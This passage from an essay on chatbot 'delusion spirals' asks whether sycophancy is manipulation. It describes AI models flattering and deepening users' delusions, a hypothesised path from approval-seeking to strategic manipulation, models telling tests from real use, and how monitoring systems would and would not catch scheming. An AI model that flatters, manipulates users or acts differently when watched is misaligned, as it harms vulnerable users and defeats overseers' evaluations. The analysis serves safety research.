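One argument against calling spirals manipulation is that the word makes them seem like stronger evidence of scheming than they are, because people usually imagine that a manipulator has a plan. Someone who reads that ChatGPT manipulated hundreds of users could easily take this as hundreds of signs that AI systems already have hidden agendas, but in the invented example the spirals raised the probability of that by only 0.3 percentage points. If researchers later established that the chatbots had only been agreeing by reflex, people who had taken the spirals as proof of scheming might also be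 slower to believe better evidence of it.

The case for safeguards against scheming doesn't depend on the spirals either. Suppose a goal-directed manipulator would do 1,000 units of harm, and monitoring that would prevent the harm costs the equivalent of 5 units. At a probability of 2%, the expected harm is 20 units, so the monitoring is worthwhile without any evidence from the spirals. If that evidence raises the probability to 2.3%, the expected harm rises to 23 units, and the decision is the same.

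The opposing argument is that if we reserve the word "manipulation" for intentional influence, we may overlook harm that no one intended. A company that searched its model for hidden goals and found none might conclude that it had no manipulation problem, even while the model kept deepening users' delusions. Akbulut and colleagues also accept low levels of harm as an indicator in their experiment, partly because influence that harms each person only slightly may add up to serious harm across a society.

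Requiring intent could also make it harder to see a dangerous model coming. Approval-seeking might develop into strategic influence in stages:

1. Training rewards approval, and the model learns to agree with people.
2. More varied training favours a model that works out what users and graders like.
3. Wherever convincing people wins approval, the model learns to convince them.
4. The model uses the same skill for some other goal.

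There is good evidence for the first stage. The results from o3 support part of the second, though they concern code-grading programs rather than people. Williams and colleagues' advice chatbot resembles the third stage, but it may have swayed its simulated users without aiming to convince them. The fourth stage is conjecture. A model could keep seeking approval indefinitely, and skill at pleasing people might not help it much in deceiving those who are on their guard.

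If this path is real, the most telling sign in the Bayesian example, persistence, would appear late. A model at the third stage would stop trying to convince people as soon as doing so reduced approval. Companies would need to look for an earlier sign, such as successive versions of a model increasingly choosing their replies according to what users will come to believe. A company that waited for proof of an independent goal before tracking this could miss the change altogether.

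On present evidence, the concern about unintended harm is stronger than the concern about strategic influence, because people are already being hurt, while the path to strategic influence is only plausible. The concern about inflated evidence is reasonable but easy to address. Researchers can call a spiral manipulation, if their definition allows it, as long as they state separately what it shows about capability, propensity, goals and harm. Newspaper headlines will not always preserve these distinctions, so it would be wise to mention the lack of evidence about goals near the top of a paper.

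### Different diagnoses need different remedies

If ChatGPT praised Brooks by reflex, the obvious remedy is to change what training rewards and to test for sycophancy in long conversations as well as short ones. Companies can make progress on this without settling any question about the chatbot's goals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025, which the company developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In sensitive conversations, the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. That is a large improvement in what the chatbot writes, but the figure doesn't measure how many fewer people became deluded.

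A model that pursues approval is harder to correct. Penalising flattery in tests might teach it only that testers dislike flattery. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Developers would need to reward qualities that don't depend on pleasing the user, such as correctness, and compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary conversations.

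Retraining a goal-directed manipulator might only teach it to hide its influence better, so developers would also have to limit what it could achieve. The measures Google lists against misalignment include restricting what a model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be better aligned. Developers could also leave important decisions about a model to people who have not spent weeks talking to it.

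Safeguards against scheming may do nothing about flattery. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system could catch a scheming model that was trying to break into a computer, but praise for a user's theory of numbers fits none of those categories. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more honest and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in their graders, which might help with both problems.

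Google's safeguards against misuse include moderating accounts and verifying users' identities. These make sense against a propagandist trying to sway an election. They would not have protected Brooks, who was using his own account for an innocent purpose and was himself the person at risk. Whatever ChatGPT was aiming at, he would have been better served by a chatbot that tracked how long the conversation had gone on, stopped praising him and suggested that he show his work to a mathematician.

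The simplest remedy, to stop rewarding thumbs-up clicks, can also help with the diagnosis. If flattery then declines everywhere, even in kinds of conversation that nobody tested, a reflex is a reasonable explanation. If it declines only in conversations that resemble the tests, the company should suspect that the model is treating testers differently from users, although a reflex that training had corrected too narrowly would look the same.
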